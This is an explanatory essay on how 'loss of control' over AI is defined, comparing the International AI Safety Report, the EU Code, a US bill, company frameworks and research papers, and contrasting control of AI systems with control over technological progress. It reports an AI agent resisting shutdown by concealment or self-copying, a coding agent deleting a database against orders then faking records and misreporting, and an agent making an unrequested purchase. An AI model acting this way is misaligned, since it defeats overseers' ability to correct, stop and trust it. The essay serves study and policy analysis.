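# Loss of control over technological progress: how it is defined, and whether it is a separate risk from AI misbehaviour

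## Two meanings of losing control

In work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), "loss of control" usually means that operators can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper about AI developers that let AI agents take over their research, uses the term this way, for a scenario in which humans "no longer have control over an AI system and its impacts".

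Some writers use "losing control" in a wider sense, to mean losing control over technological progress. People have this control if they can set or change the pace and direction of technological development through their institutions. They could lack it even if every AI system did as its operator told it.

Both ideas are called "loss of control". *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to extract chains of reasoning from what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. Among the pessimistic arguments about existential risk, 14 chains involved a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) whose goals leave no place for humans, and another 11 involved technology outpacing human oversight. The paper classifies both groups as "loss of control". One podcast is a narrow sample, so the counts are weak evidence of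 how common each idea is elsewhere. The paper also found that speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises unspoken, which may partly explain why the two meanings are so easily confused.

### Misalignment, misuse, pace and direction

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, and the system itself may be working properly. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers often add structural risk as a third category. This risk arises from incentives that many actors share and can occur without malice or malfunction. They also observe that most of the literature ties loss of control to misalignment.

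Misalignment and loss of control are closely linked but distinct. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) count control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A misaligned system might therefore stay under control as long as the safety measures around it hold, although Uuk and colleagues add that researchers dispute whether any measures would hold against a highly capable system.

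Sources disagree about whether the reverse combination, an aligned system that nobody controls, is possible. *Separating the “control problem” from the “alignment problem”*, a forum post, puts the two properties in a two-by-two table. One cell holds a very capable AI that shares humanity's aims but has no kill switch and no monitor. The post's author thinks humanity might flourish in that world while worrying about a rare but serious mistake. Uuk and colleagues rule this combination out because, in their account, a perfectly aligned system remains controllable. An aligned system can be out of control if alignment only means sharing people's aims, but not if it also includes a willingness to accept correction.

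Pace is how fast new technical capabilities appear. Direction is which technologies people develop, and which they delay or leave undeveloped. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) raises both when he asks how far humanity should go with AI, and in what direction. Either can change with little effect on the other. For example, a government that doubles its funding for every field of research increases the pace but leaves the direction roughly the same. A ban on one class of weapon changes the direction, but may not slow the development of other technologies.

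*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 AI Impacts wiki page by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, distinguishes the pace of change from the speed at which a machine works ("x-risk" means existential risk). An AI system that acts much faster than the worker it replaces is a problem for whoever supervises it. The pace of change becomes a wider problem when new AI systems, new weapons or social changes arrive much sooner than comparable ones used to, because everyone affected has less time to prepare. The page compares the situation to a car whose driver has no time to react, so even perfect brakes are no use. By the same comparison, a faster pace does no damage if reactions speed up with it, and AI Impacts lists as a counterargument that AI will probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them.

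### Control by whom, over what, and to what degree

A claim that "we" are losing control is incomplete until it is clear who had control, what they controlled, and how much control they are losing.

Whether control has been lost depends partly on who is meant to hold it. Uuk and colleagues adopt the developer's point of view, and they point out that a system that faithfully pursues its developer's objectives may refuse a user's instruction, in which case the developer has control and the user does not. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that one group can be in control while another has lost it in the same situation.

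Chin and colleagues complain that most authors discuss control of the AI itself and say little about control of the things people ultimately care about, such as a reliable supply of food. Authors often imply that losing control of the AI means losing control of those things too, without showing how. Chin and colleagues think enough disruption could leave people unable to get what they want even if no AI gained any power.

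Control also comes in degrees, even when a system behaves well. Uuk and colleagues borrow a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, a system follows orders literally, which can do harm and is sometimes impossible, as with the order "disobey me". Under implicit control, it applies common sense to the order. Under intention-based control, it works out what the person probably wants. Under delegated control, it acts without waiting for a command, based on its own estimate of what people would approve. Each step leaves more interpretation to the system, so a developer who wants fewer accidents from literal obedience has to give up some control. Yampolskiy considers control lost at the delegated end.

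Losses of control also vary in degree. Uuk and colleagues report a classification by Stix and others in which a "deviation" is mild and easy to interrupt, a "bounded" loss of control is severe but can still be interrupted, and a "strict" loss is severe and hard to interrupt. Control over technological progress has similar degrees. For example, a government that can delay a technology by five years but cannot prevent it has some control over the pace of progress and little over its direction.

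### Turing, Good and Wiener

Neither meaning is new. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 passage in which the British mathematician Alan Turing discussed control of a system. Turing wrote that machines might come to think more intelligently than people, and he considered "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a remedy. The off switch is still central to the narrower meaning. Turing did not treat it as certain to work, and he added that even if it kept the machines subservient, people "should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

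The statistician I. J. Good went further, and his texts are harder to place under one meaning. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, after which "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over to machines". Humans would then have given up all control over the direction of technological progress, but Good did not treat this as the danger. He thought the result would be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings, which people would now call alignment.

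Good (1962) described this in more detail three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined people teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and cheaper one. He expected an "explosive" development of science to follow, meaning one far faster than any before, and thought human scientists might have to accept a lesser role. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also thought that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict. He does not mention the danger that one country might use such a machine to dominate the others. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would probably decide to merge.

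The best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Those activities include designing machines, so it could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. (Writers now use the phrase for AI systems speeding up AI research so much that years of AI progress take months or less.) The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition concerns control of a system. In the abstract, Good also says that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, and declines to guess on what principles, which concerns the direction of technological progress.

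Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people can lose control of a machine even if it does not resist them. He started from programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed them. People may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, he argued, but they may not understand it until long after it has finished its task, when criticism is useless. For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may have a working off switch and still bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

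Wiener closed the article with the development of science. The factory machine is too fast for the person, but he saw the opposite problem in science, where fifty years are like a day in a person's life, so each scientist sees only a small part of a process whose results may or may not serve human ends. He called it naive to assume that the faster people rush ahead to use new powers, the better. This is already a worry about control over technological progress, but mainly because progress takes too long for one person to survey. The idea that progress might become too quick or too strange to follow is about as old. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* traces the word "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann, who used it in the 1950s for a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensible.

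### Four test cases

Most of the disagreement about the wider meaning is easier to follow with particular situations in view. The four below are simplified on purpose.

In case A, an operator orders an AI agent (a system that plans and acts over many steps without supervision) to stop, and the agent works against the order, for example by concealing what it is doing or copying itself to a computer outside the operator's reach. Uuk and colleagues focus on this kind of case because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. They examine evidence on eight properties, including self-preservation, strategic deception and autonomous replication. All eight are properties of a model, so evidence about them cannot show whether people are able to slow a technology down.

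In case B, every AI system obeys its developer. Each developer would rather they all slowed down than all raced, but would rather race than slow down alone, because a company that slows down alone loses its position and changes little. So they all race. Aguirre calls the present course of AI development both an unchecked race and an "implicit choice". It is doubtful that anyone in case B has made such a choice, because each developer controls its own systems and budget but not the overall pace.

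In case C, officials at a research ministry ask an AI system which projects to fund. They are free to reject any recommendation, but they cannot follow the reasoning behind it, and after some years they approve whatever the system recommends. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, calls this passive loss of control, as opposed to the active kind in case A. Uuk and colleagues attribute it to competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems. Wiener's description of ataxia is a useful comparison. A patient with ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, yet he cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, the officials can refuse a recommendation but lack the information they need to know when they should.

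In case D, one company or state has obedient AI systems far ahead of everyone else's and uses them to decide which technologies the rest of the world will get, and when. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a "human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence" among the challenges that a rapid acceleration of AI progress would bring. Case D is somewhat broader than a takeover, because the company or state might make these decisions for everyone without formally seizing power.

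| Case | Does an AI misbehave? | Who controls the AI systems? | Who lacks control, and over what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Nobody, or nobody reliably | The operator, over the system |
| B | No | Each developer controls its own | The developers together, and everyone else, over the pace |
| C | Nobody can tell | The officials, on paper | The officials and the public, over the direction of research |
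| D | No | One company or state | Everyone else, over pace and direction |

Only case A plainly involves misbehaviour by an AI. Case C could also involve it, but the officials cannot tell whether the recommendations are excellent or serve an aim that nobody intended. Case D is misuse if the company or state means harm, but the rest of the world has no more say if the company or state sincerely believes it is choosing well for everyone. Case B is the clearest example of a structural risk because it involves neither a misbehaving AI nor anyone who means harm.

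Who has reason to worry depends partly on whether cases B, C and D are the same risk as case A, a different risk, or not a loss of control at all. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would confer, whether or not a rogue system escapes. Nielsen also argues that many people who find rogue systems implausible have wrongly dismissed existential risk altogether. If B, C and D are forms of A, someone who finds A far-fetched can dismiss all four. If they are separate risks, doubting rogue AI gives that person no reason to expect that the developers in case B will manage to slow down.

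## How official bodies and companies define loss of control of an AI system

Official reports, laws and company policies almost always use "loss of control" in the narrower sense of losing control of an AI system. They differ on how lasting the loss must be, how much damage it must do, and whether an AI system must have misbehaved. The last difference matters most for the wider sense, loss of control over technological progress, because a definition that doesn't require misbehaviour might also cover some cases of it.

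There is no standard definition of loss of control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, looked for one in writing about AI and in older industries, but the older industries were little help. In car safety, the phrase can refer to a swerve that takes a car off the driver's intended path. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. Writers on AI disagree about how capable a system would have to be. Some think only a superintelligence could cause a loss of control, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks a "sufficiently capable machine" could.

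### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation where at least one general-purpose AI system is operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". This definition has the widest official backing, since the report's advisory panel included experts nominated by 30 countries.

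This definition is demanding because it excludes cases where someone still controls the system, such as a thief who steals and commands it, and cases with a clear path back, such as a system that ignores its operator but that the operator can unplug the next day. The report also defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour when it acts in unwanted ways. This makes the report an exception to Chin and colleagues' complaint that official texts leave the word undefined.

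Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues distinguish active from passive loss of control. In the active form, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. It might do so because it is misaligned, but this can also happen without misalignment if someone tells the system to behave this way. A single person with a capable enough system could order it to resist all interference and ignore any later orders. If the system obeyed, everyone would lose control of it, including the person who gave the order.

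In the passive form, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and meaningful oversight stops. The decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast to check, or people may trust the systems so much that they stop checking. The evidence comes partly from research on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it. Competition can make this worse, because a company or government may delegate more than it would like in order to keep up with a rival. The report gives the passive form one paragraph and the active form the rest of its discussion, and notes that researchers have studied the passive form very little.

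The passive form does not fit the report's own definition well. The officials in case C, who approve whatever research projects an AI system recommends, can no longer oversee the system properly, but they could stop using it tomorrow, so they have a path back to control. People who stop checking a system only because they trust it have not lost any ability. One could reply that a path is not "clear" to people who see no reason to take it, but the report does not make that argument.

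The definition also does not require a catastrophe. Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues point out that computer viruses have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet. An AI system might similarly escape everyone's control permanently but do only limited harm.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, may have relaxed the condition about regaining control. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the new edition defines loss of control as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control, where regaining control "can be expensive or even impossible". That would include a loss that people can reverse at great expense, a case that Stix and colleagues thought the 2025 wording left open. However, ASIS International is paraphrasing, so the change may be smaller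 than it looks. The legal blog Inside Privacy lists three abilities that, according to the 2026 edition, could lead to such scenarios, all of which belong to the active form of loss of control: evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown.

### Law and company policy

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act, defines loss of control much more broadly. Stix and colleagues quote it as covering risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough, even briefly. The Code adds that such risks "may emerge from misalignment with human intent or values", which allows for other causes.

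If loss of control literally means that people cannot reliably direct an AI system, it has already happened. Stix and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's entire production database after users had told it to change nothing. They also describe OpenAI's agent Operator buying a product when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases. They argue that the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and that a single deleted database meets neither condition. They add that none of the concrete scenarios they found in the literature involves so small a loss. The first argument is stronger, because people who write scenarios about AI risk tend to choose disasters, and the lack of minor incidents in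 their work is therefore weak evidence of what the drafters intended.

In the United States, California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models have to identify and report. A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, spells out what the term means. Under the bill, a loss-of-control scenario is one in which an AI system does any of the following:

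- acts contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set
- changes its operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity

Read literally, the list is even broader than the EU's wording, since a chatbot that ignores an instruction to answer in French has acted contrary to its instructions. But it is narrower in that every item describes something an AI system does, so the bill has no equivalent of passive loss of control.

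Company policies also focus on how models behave. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) report that Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 to address misaligned models that might interfere with an operator's ability to direct, modify or shut down their operations. The EU Code lists the same three abilities, but it would also cover an operator who lost them through carelessness, without interference from the model. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI discusses loss of control among the societal impacts in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. Companies probably focus on model behaviour partly because a developer can test its own model for signs of resistance before releasing it.

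### Warning levels and the Singapore Consensus

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse unwanted outcomes. To detect when such a state is approaching, they borrow a method that US intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. The method distinguishes indicators (what to watch for) from indications (documented cases of it).

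The paper proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, the pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and a gradual drift away from safe behaviour. The indications then determine a warning level:

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
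| 2 | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated incidents in products |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across products, or two indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections do not work, and harm occurs at scale |

The scale mixes two quantities, because levels 1 to 3 mostly track how much evidence has accumulated, while level 5 describes how much control people have lost. The deleted database is hard to place on it. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the coding agent also created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that it could not be undone. They count the incident as deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming, which are three of the table's four marks of level 4. The missing mark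 is widespread incidents. Stix and colleagues do not count the same event as a loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level the world has reached, and their paper does not make clear whether one mark is enough or a case needs all of them.

IST's paper also distinguishes loss of control *of* AI from loss of control *to* AI, which is closer to the wider meaning. Loss of control *of* AI occurs when a system bypasses its safeguards, copies itself or conducts its own research without authorisation. Loss of control *to* AI occurs when people gradually give up decisions to AI systems, by choice or because circumstances leave them little alternative. The paper compares this with the Soviet Union, whose citizens gradually gave up property and free speech to a party that many had at first supported. But the seven indicators all concern the behaviour of AI systems, so observers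 who relied on them could report level 0 while a society gradually handed over its decisions to systems that behaved well.

The 2025 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by scientists from several countries, described loss of control in nearly the same words as the International AI Safety Report, as systems being outside human control with no clear path back. The new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed so that it behaves as desired. Control in this sense is something people do, whereas in the International AI Safety Report it is something they are able to do. Under the new Singapore definition, the officials in case C lose control when they stop checking, even if they could start again.

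Casper and Mindermann apply the idea to AI companies. Developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety tests, so human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. Casper and Mindermann want both the systems and the processes around them to remain controllable. Their concern extends beyond a single disobedient model, because human operators could lose track of how a company develops its AI even if each system did its assigned job.

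### Apollo Research's three degrees

To determine how serious an event must be to count as loss of control, Stix and colleagues examined the disasters that writers on AI describe. They started with 130 works and applied three filters.

1. They kept passages that told a detailed story, or made a detailed argument, about how an AI system could cause a particular outcome.
2. They kept the scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions, those of the EU Code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the 2025 International AI Safety Report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus. This left 40.
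3. They kept the scenarios whose outcome was specific enough for an estimate of its economic cost. This left 12.

Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction, two others involve engineered pandemics, and another two involve disruption of critical infrastructure. The remaining four are a large war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. Stix and colleagues found an existing cost estimate for the same or a similar event for half of the scenarios, and made their own rough calculations for the rest.

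They then plotted each scenario by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping the AI system from doing more and stopping the process it has set off. They compare this to halting a row of dominoes mid-fall, without having to stand the fallen ones up again. They measure both severity and persistence by economic cost, reasoning that disasters cost more when they affect more people and when they last longer.

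Two boundaries divide the graph into three classes. The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which classed a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion (about $1.4 billion adjusted for inflation). The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

- A **Deviation** falls below the lower boundary. It causes some harm but is easy to contain. None of the 12 scenarios is in this class, and Stix and colleagues do not regard it as loss of control.
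- A **Bounded** loss of control lies between the two boundaries. It causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. Eight scenarios are here, including one in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and recovery is slow even after people take the systems offline.
- A **Strict** loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent. The four extinction scenarios are here. This is a higher bar than the summary by Uuk and colleagues suggests, since an event can be severe and hard to interrupt and still be Bounded.

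The numbers on the axes need care. Both run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units, where 0 stands for $1 and 100 for $550 trillion, and the scale between them is logarithmic:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Each tenfold increase in cost therefore adds about 6.8 points. The lower boundary is at 62, and the cheapest of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, is at about 71. A score of 50 corresponds to about $23 million, so reading it as "half as bad as extinction" would overstate the cost by a factor of more than ten million.

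The graph ranks the scenarios by estimated cost and shows a gap at the bottom, since the lowest estimated cost is about 20 times the lower boundary. But it cannot show how severity relates to persistence, because Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes, which puts every scenario on the diagonal. They say severity and persistence are roughly equivalent for these 12 scenarios, and they list cases where the two differ as a subject for later research. The computer viruses in the International AI Safety Report are such a case, since they are very hard to eradicate but did not make the internet collapse.

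The graph also cannot show how likely any scenario is, or which kinds of loss people most often have in mind. Requiring a price favours outcomes that are easy to price, and Stix and colleagues concede that extinction is unusually easy. They left human disempowerment out of the taxonomy because it is too uncertain, and they list how to quantify disempowerment without extinction as an open question. The graph therefore omits a world in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. This omission results from the method and is not evidence that such a world is harmless or unlikely.

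Stix and colleagues argue that a Bounded or Strict loss of control is likely to happen eventually. Their argument depends on the idea of a "state of vulnerability". Society is in this state when an advanced AI system has, or could obtain by itself, enough access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. People might create this state by misjudging the risks, accepting them because the system is useful, or giving in to pressure to keep up with competitors. An AI system might also create it by taking access that nobody meant to give it.

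In their account, the trigger is always a malfunction, either misalignment or a "pure malfunction" in which the system simply breaks. They illustrate pure malfunction with a rare string of text that some of OpenAI's early language models could not process. When a user asked what the string referred to, the model explained the word "distribute" instead. They conclude that every deployment in a state of vulnerability is "a roll of the dice", because nobody can prove that such failures will never happen.

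The conclusion that a loss of control must eventually happen also assumes that the chance of failure does not keep shrinking. If each of 1,000 independent deployments has a 0.1% chance of triggering a loss of control, the chance of at least one is about 63%, and it approaches certainty as deployments continue. If safeguards instead halved the chance with each deployment, the total chance would always stay below 0.2%. Reality is probably somewhere between these two cases. Stix and colleagues themselves think that good enough defences might keep a loss of control "suspended" indefinitely.

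Stix and colleagues also differ from the International AI Safety Report on when control is lost. Suppose a government lets AI systems it cannot understand run its power grid, courts and research funding, and nothing has yet gone wrong. Under the report's definition, this could already be passive loss of control. Stix and colleagues would call it a state of vulnerability, with the loss beginning only when something malfunctions.

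### The definitions compared

| Definition | What is lost? | Who loses it? | Must the AI act against people? | Must the loss be permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | The ability to oversee a system and adjust or halt it | Everyone | No, in the passive form | Not necessarily, but there is no clear path back |
| EU Code of Practice | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | "Humans", without saying which | No | No |
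| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The system's compliance with instructions, rules and intended goals | Designers or operators | It must at least depart from what they intended | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025 revision) | The ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | The operator | Yes | No |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | The ability to prevent, contain or reverse unwanted outcomes | The operator | It must exceed its authorised constraints | Not necessarily, but the operator cannot reverse the outcome |
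| Casper and Mindermann (definition of control) | Monitoring and intervention | Whoever should be doing them | No | No |
| Stix and colleagues | The ability to interrupt serious harm easily | Society, or all of humanity | No, but something must malfunction | Only in the Strict class |

Every definition can cover test case A, in which an agent works against an order to stop, but some do so only under certain conditions. Suppose the agent copies itself to an outside computer, and the operator finds and deletes the copy the next morning. The definitions in the EU Code and the Senate bill cover this. The 2025 International AI Safety Report's definition does not, because the operator had a clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues would call it a Deviation unless it cost more than about $1.4 billion.

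No definition covers case B, in which developers with obedient systems race although they would all rather slow down, because each developer can still direct, modify and shut down its own models. Several of the documents discuss competition as a cause of loss of control. Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues warn that it can lead companies and countries to accept greater risks, and Stix and colleagues expect it to push society towards a state of vulnerability, but neither treats the inability to slow down as itself a loss of control.

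Case D, in which one company or state uses obedient systems to decide which technologies everyone else gets, also falls outside the definition, because those systems are not "outside of anyone's control". Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues recognise that AI could have catastrophic consequences without any loss of control, for example through malicious use or market concentration.

Their definition of misalignment is broader. Depending on the context, an AI system can be misaligned with the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole. The 2026 edition, in a passage that ASIS International quotes, also refers to goals that conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society more broadly". By that definition, the systems in case D could fully obey their owner and still be misaligned with society. Whether the wider loss is misalignment therefore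 depends partly on whose intentions the systems are judged against.

The definitions disagree about Case C. It matches the passive form of loss of control, and under Casper and Mindermann's definition, the officials have stopped exercising control. The EU Code might cover it, if directing a system "reliably" requires knowing when it has gone wrong. The Senate bill covers it only if the recommendations secretly depart from what the officials intended, and the officials cannot find out whether they do. Stix and colleagues would class it as at most a vulnerability until a malfunction causes enough damage.

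### Where passive loss of control belongs

The International AI Safety Report has a place for each of these concerns, but not the same place. According to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, the 2026 edition divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control under malfunctions and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks. The 2025 edition had the same three groups, but its chapter on systemic risks had no section on autonomy. (The EU uses "systemic risk" differently. The Code applies the term to loss of control itself, whereas in the International AI Safety Report it means broader societal risks that go beyond the capabilities of individual models.)

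"Malfunction" is an odd label for passive loss of control, because in case C the system may work exactly as its developer intended while the officials have stopped judging for themselves. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, can also count as either a malfunction or a change in society. In 2025, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues used it to support the idea of passive loss of control. AI Governance Tracker's summary of the 2026 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists it under risks to human autonomy, along with the finding that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking.

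Passive loss of control can therefore occur without misbehaviour, since an official definition accepts that people can lose control through opacity, speed, trust or competition while every AI system does as it was told. But it covers only decisions that people have delegated. If a hospital stops checking an AI system's diagnoses, it may lose control of that system without any effect on the pace or direction of technological progress. If a research ministry stops checking which projects an AI system funds, or an AI company stops understanding how its systems develop their successors, people lose control of both the system and the direction of research. The developers in case B have delegated nothing, and each of them may understand its own systems perfectly, so even the passive form does not cover their inability to slow down.

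## Definitions that start from what people can still decide

Each developer in case B can switch off its own AI systems, but none can slow the race. A definition that covers this problem has to start from what people can bring about rather than from how a machine behaves. Chin and colleagues offer a general definition of this kind. Philosophers writing about power and researchers writing about structural risk supply other useful parts of a definition, but none of them defines control over technological progress itself.

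### Setting and getting goals

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or "set and get goals" for short. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a range of such states. On this view, power over one's surroundings is useful but not enough, since a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook will still go hungry.

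The definition excludes goals that nobody can plausibly achieve, such as travelling faster than light or reliably winning a lottery without cheating. It also excludes outcomes that will happen whatever people do, such as the sun rising tomorrow, which people may want but don't control.

An "entity" is whoever sets a goal, and a "system" is whatever the entity uses to achieve it, which can include far more than AI. The two can overlap. When the United States set out to put a man on the moon, the system included up to 400,000 workers, many of whom were Americans and so also part of the entity. A research community or humanity as a whole can be an entity, because an entity doesn't need a single mind or a chain of command.

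Control has four requirements, and an office with a thermostat illustrates most of them.

- **Setting and resetting goals.** Someone has to be able to choose a temperature, and to choose again when circumstances change.
- **A control loop.** The system senses the temperature, decides what to do, intervenes, and starts again. To decide well, it needs a good enough model of how the room will respond.
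- **Requisite variety.** The cyberneticist Ross Ashby used this term for having enough capacity to counter whatever disturbances the environment produces. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year.
- **Aligned sub-goals.** The parts of a system must not work against each other. Suppose one manager dismisses staff to cut costs while another hires staff to raise output. Each serves a real goal of the company, and together they achieve neither. Alignment in this sense applies to people and departments as well as to AI.

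People may have less control in practice than in principle. An office with a powerful enough heater will still freeze in a blizzard if the owner has capped the heater to save fuel. Similarly, a government that has the legal power to halt a line of research but is unwilling to use it has less control than its laws suggest.

Chin and colleagues also express control as a function, f(g, s), which is "yes" when system s can reliably achieve a plausible goal g. An entity is in control of g if it has such a system available. It can therefore be in control of one goal and not of another, even if one is a step towards the other. For example, a country might be able to ban a chemical at home but not keep it out of the atmosphere.

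Chin and colleagues consider an entity to be in control in general, not just with respect to a particular goal, if every goal it sets is plausible and it has a system that can achieve each one. People can meet this condition by setting easier goals. The definition leaves it to those who set a goal, and to the context, to determine what is plausible, so a society convinced that nobody can steer technology might stop trying, set only modest goals, achieve them all and count as being in control. Chin and colleagues list the inability to set goals in one area as a partial loss of control, which covers some of these cases, but not a society that could set a goal and wrongly believes that doing so would be pointless.

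### How humanity can fail

Humanity has no central authority, explicit objectives or deliberately designed control loop. Its goals emerge from what billions of people and many institutions do. Chin and colleagues still think it sometimes behaves like a single entity, and their best example involves a technology, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). People detected that CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, decided collectively to ban them, and enforced the bans. The ozone layer then gradually began to recover.

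Each of the four requirements can fail at this scale. Goal-setting would fail if an ideology persuaded people to let machines choose their goals. Chin and colleagues point to "AI successionists", who are open to digital species replacing humanity, and to a 2015 attempt to found a religion around a godhead based on AI. They concede that some of these movements may not have lasted long. As a safeguard, they recommend that humanity set its goals slowly, and they suggest that the slowness people criticise in the United Nations and international treaties may be an advantage. This is reasonable advice for choosing goals, but it is less reassuring if the technology changes faster than the treaties.

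Chin and colleagues use war as their example of a failing control loop. Earlier weapons expanded what armies could do, whereas AI can also take over some of the decisions about what they will do. Chin and colleagues know of no evidence that AI has yet pushed humanity towards a conflict. They are more worried about the argument that one side must adopt AI because the other might, which they call a prisoner's dilemma that can leave everyone at greater risk. The developers in case B face the same dilemma.

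Humanity can absorb shocks because its many peoples and institutions do things in different ways, so they rarely all fail at once. By late 2025, however, three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the market for business access to large language models. If institutions everywhere rely on a few similar models, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Chin and colleagues suggest borrowing from bank regulation, which requires the most systemically important banks to hold more capital. Regulators keep the top category empty to deter any bank from growing into it.

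Goals can also drift away from what people would choose on reflection. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment by Gauthier and others on about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they switched back to a chronological feed. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking algorithm can change what people think without anyone choosing the result, but much weaker evidence about the goals of humanity, because it measured political attitudes on one platform.

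In all of these cases, people can lose control without an AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give smaller examples that show this more clearly. If people flood courts with fake evidence made by AI, judges may no longer be able to decide cases properly, even though no AI is deciding them instead. The payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant, which handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for its staff. But Klarna had lost the capacity to handle unusual cases, which the assistant hadn't gained, so service in those cases deteriorated and the company committed to rehiring people.

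The definition makes loss of control very common. Chin and colleagues accept this, noting that people miss trains and governments lose elections all the time. They distinguish losses by who has lost control, at what level, and whether the loss is recoverable. For example, the *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but not with five, so the crew could have lost control of part of the ship and still reached New York. This is a sensible way to rank losses, but it means the term "loss of control" no longer implies that a loss is serious.

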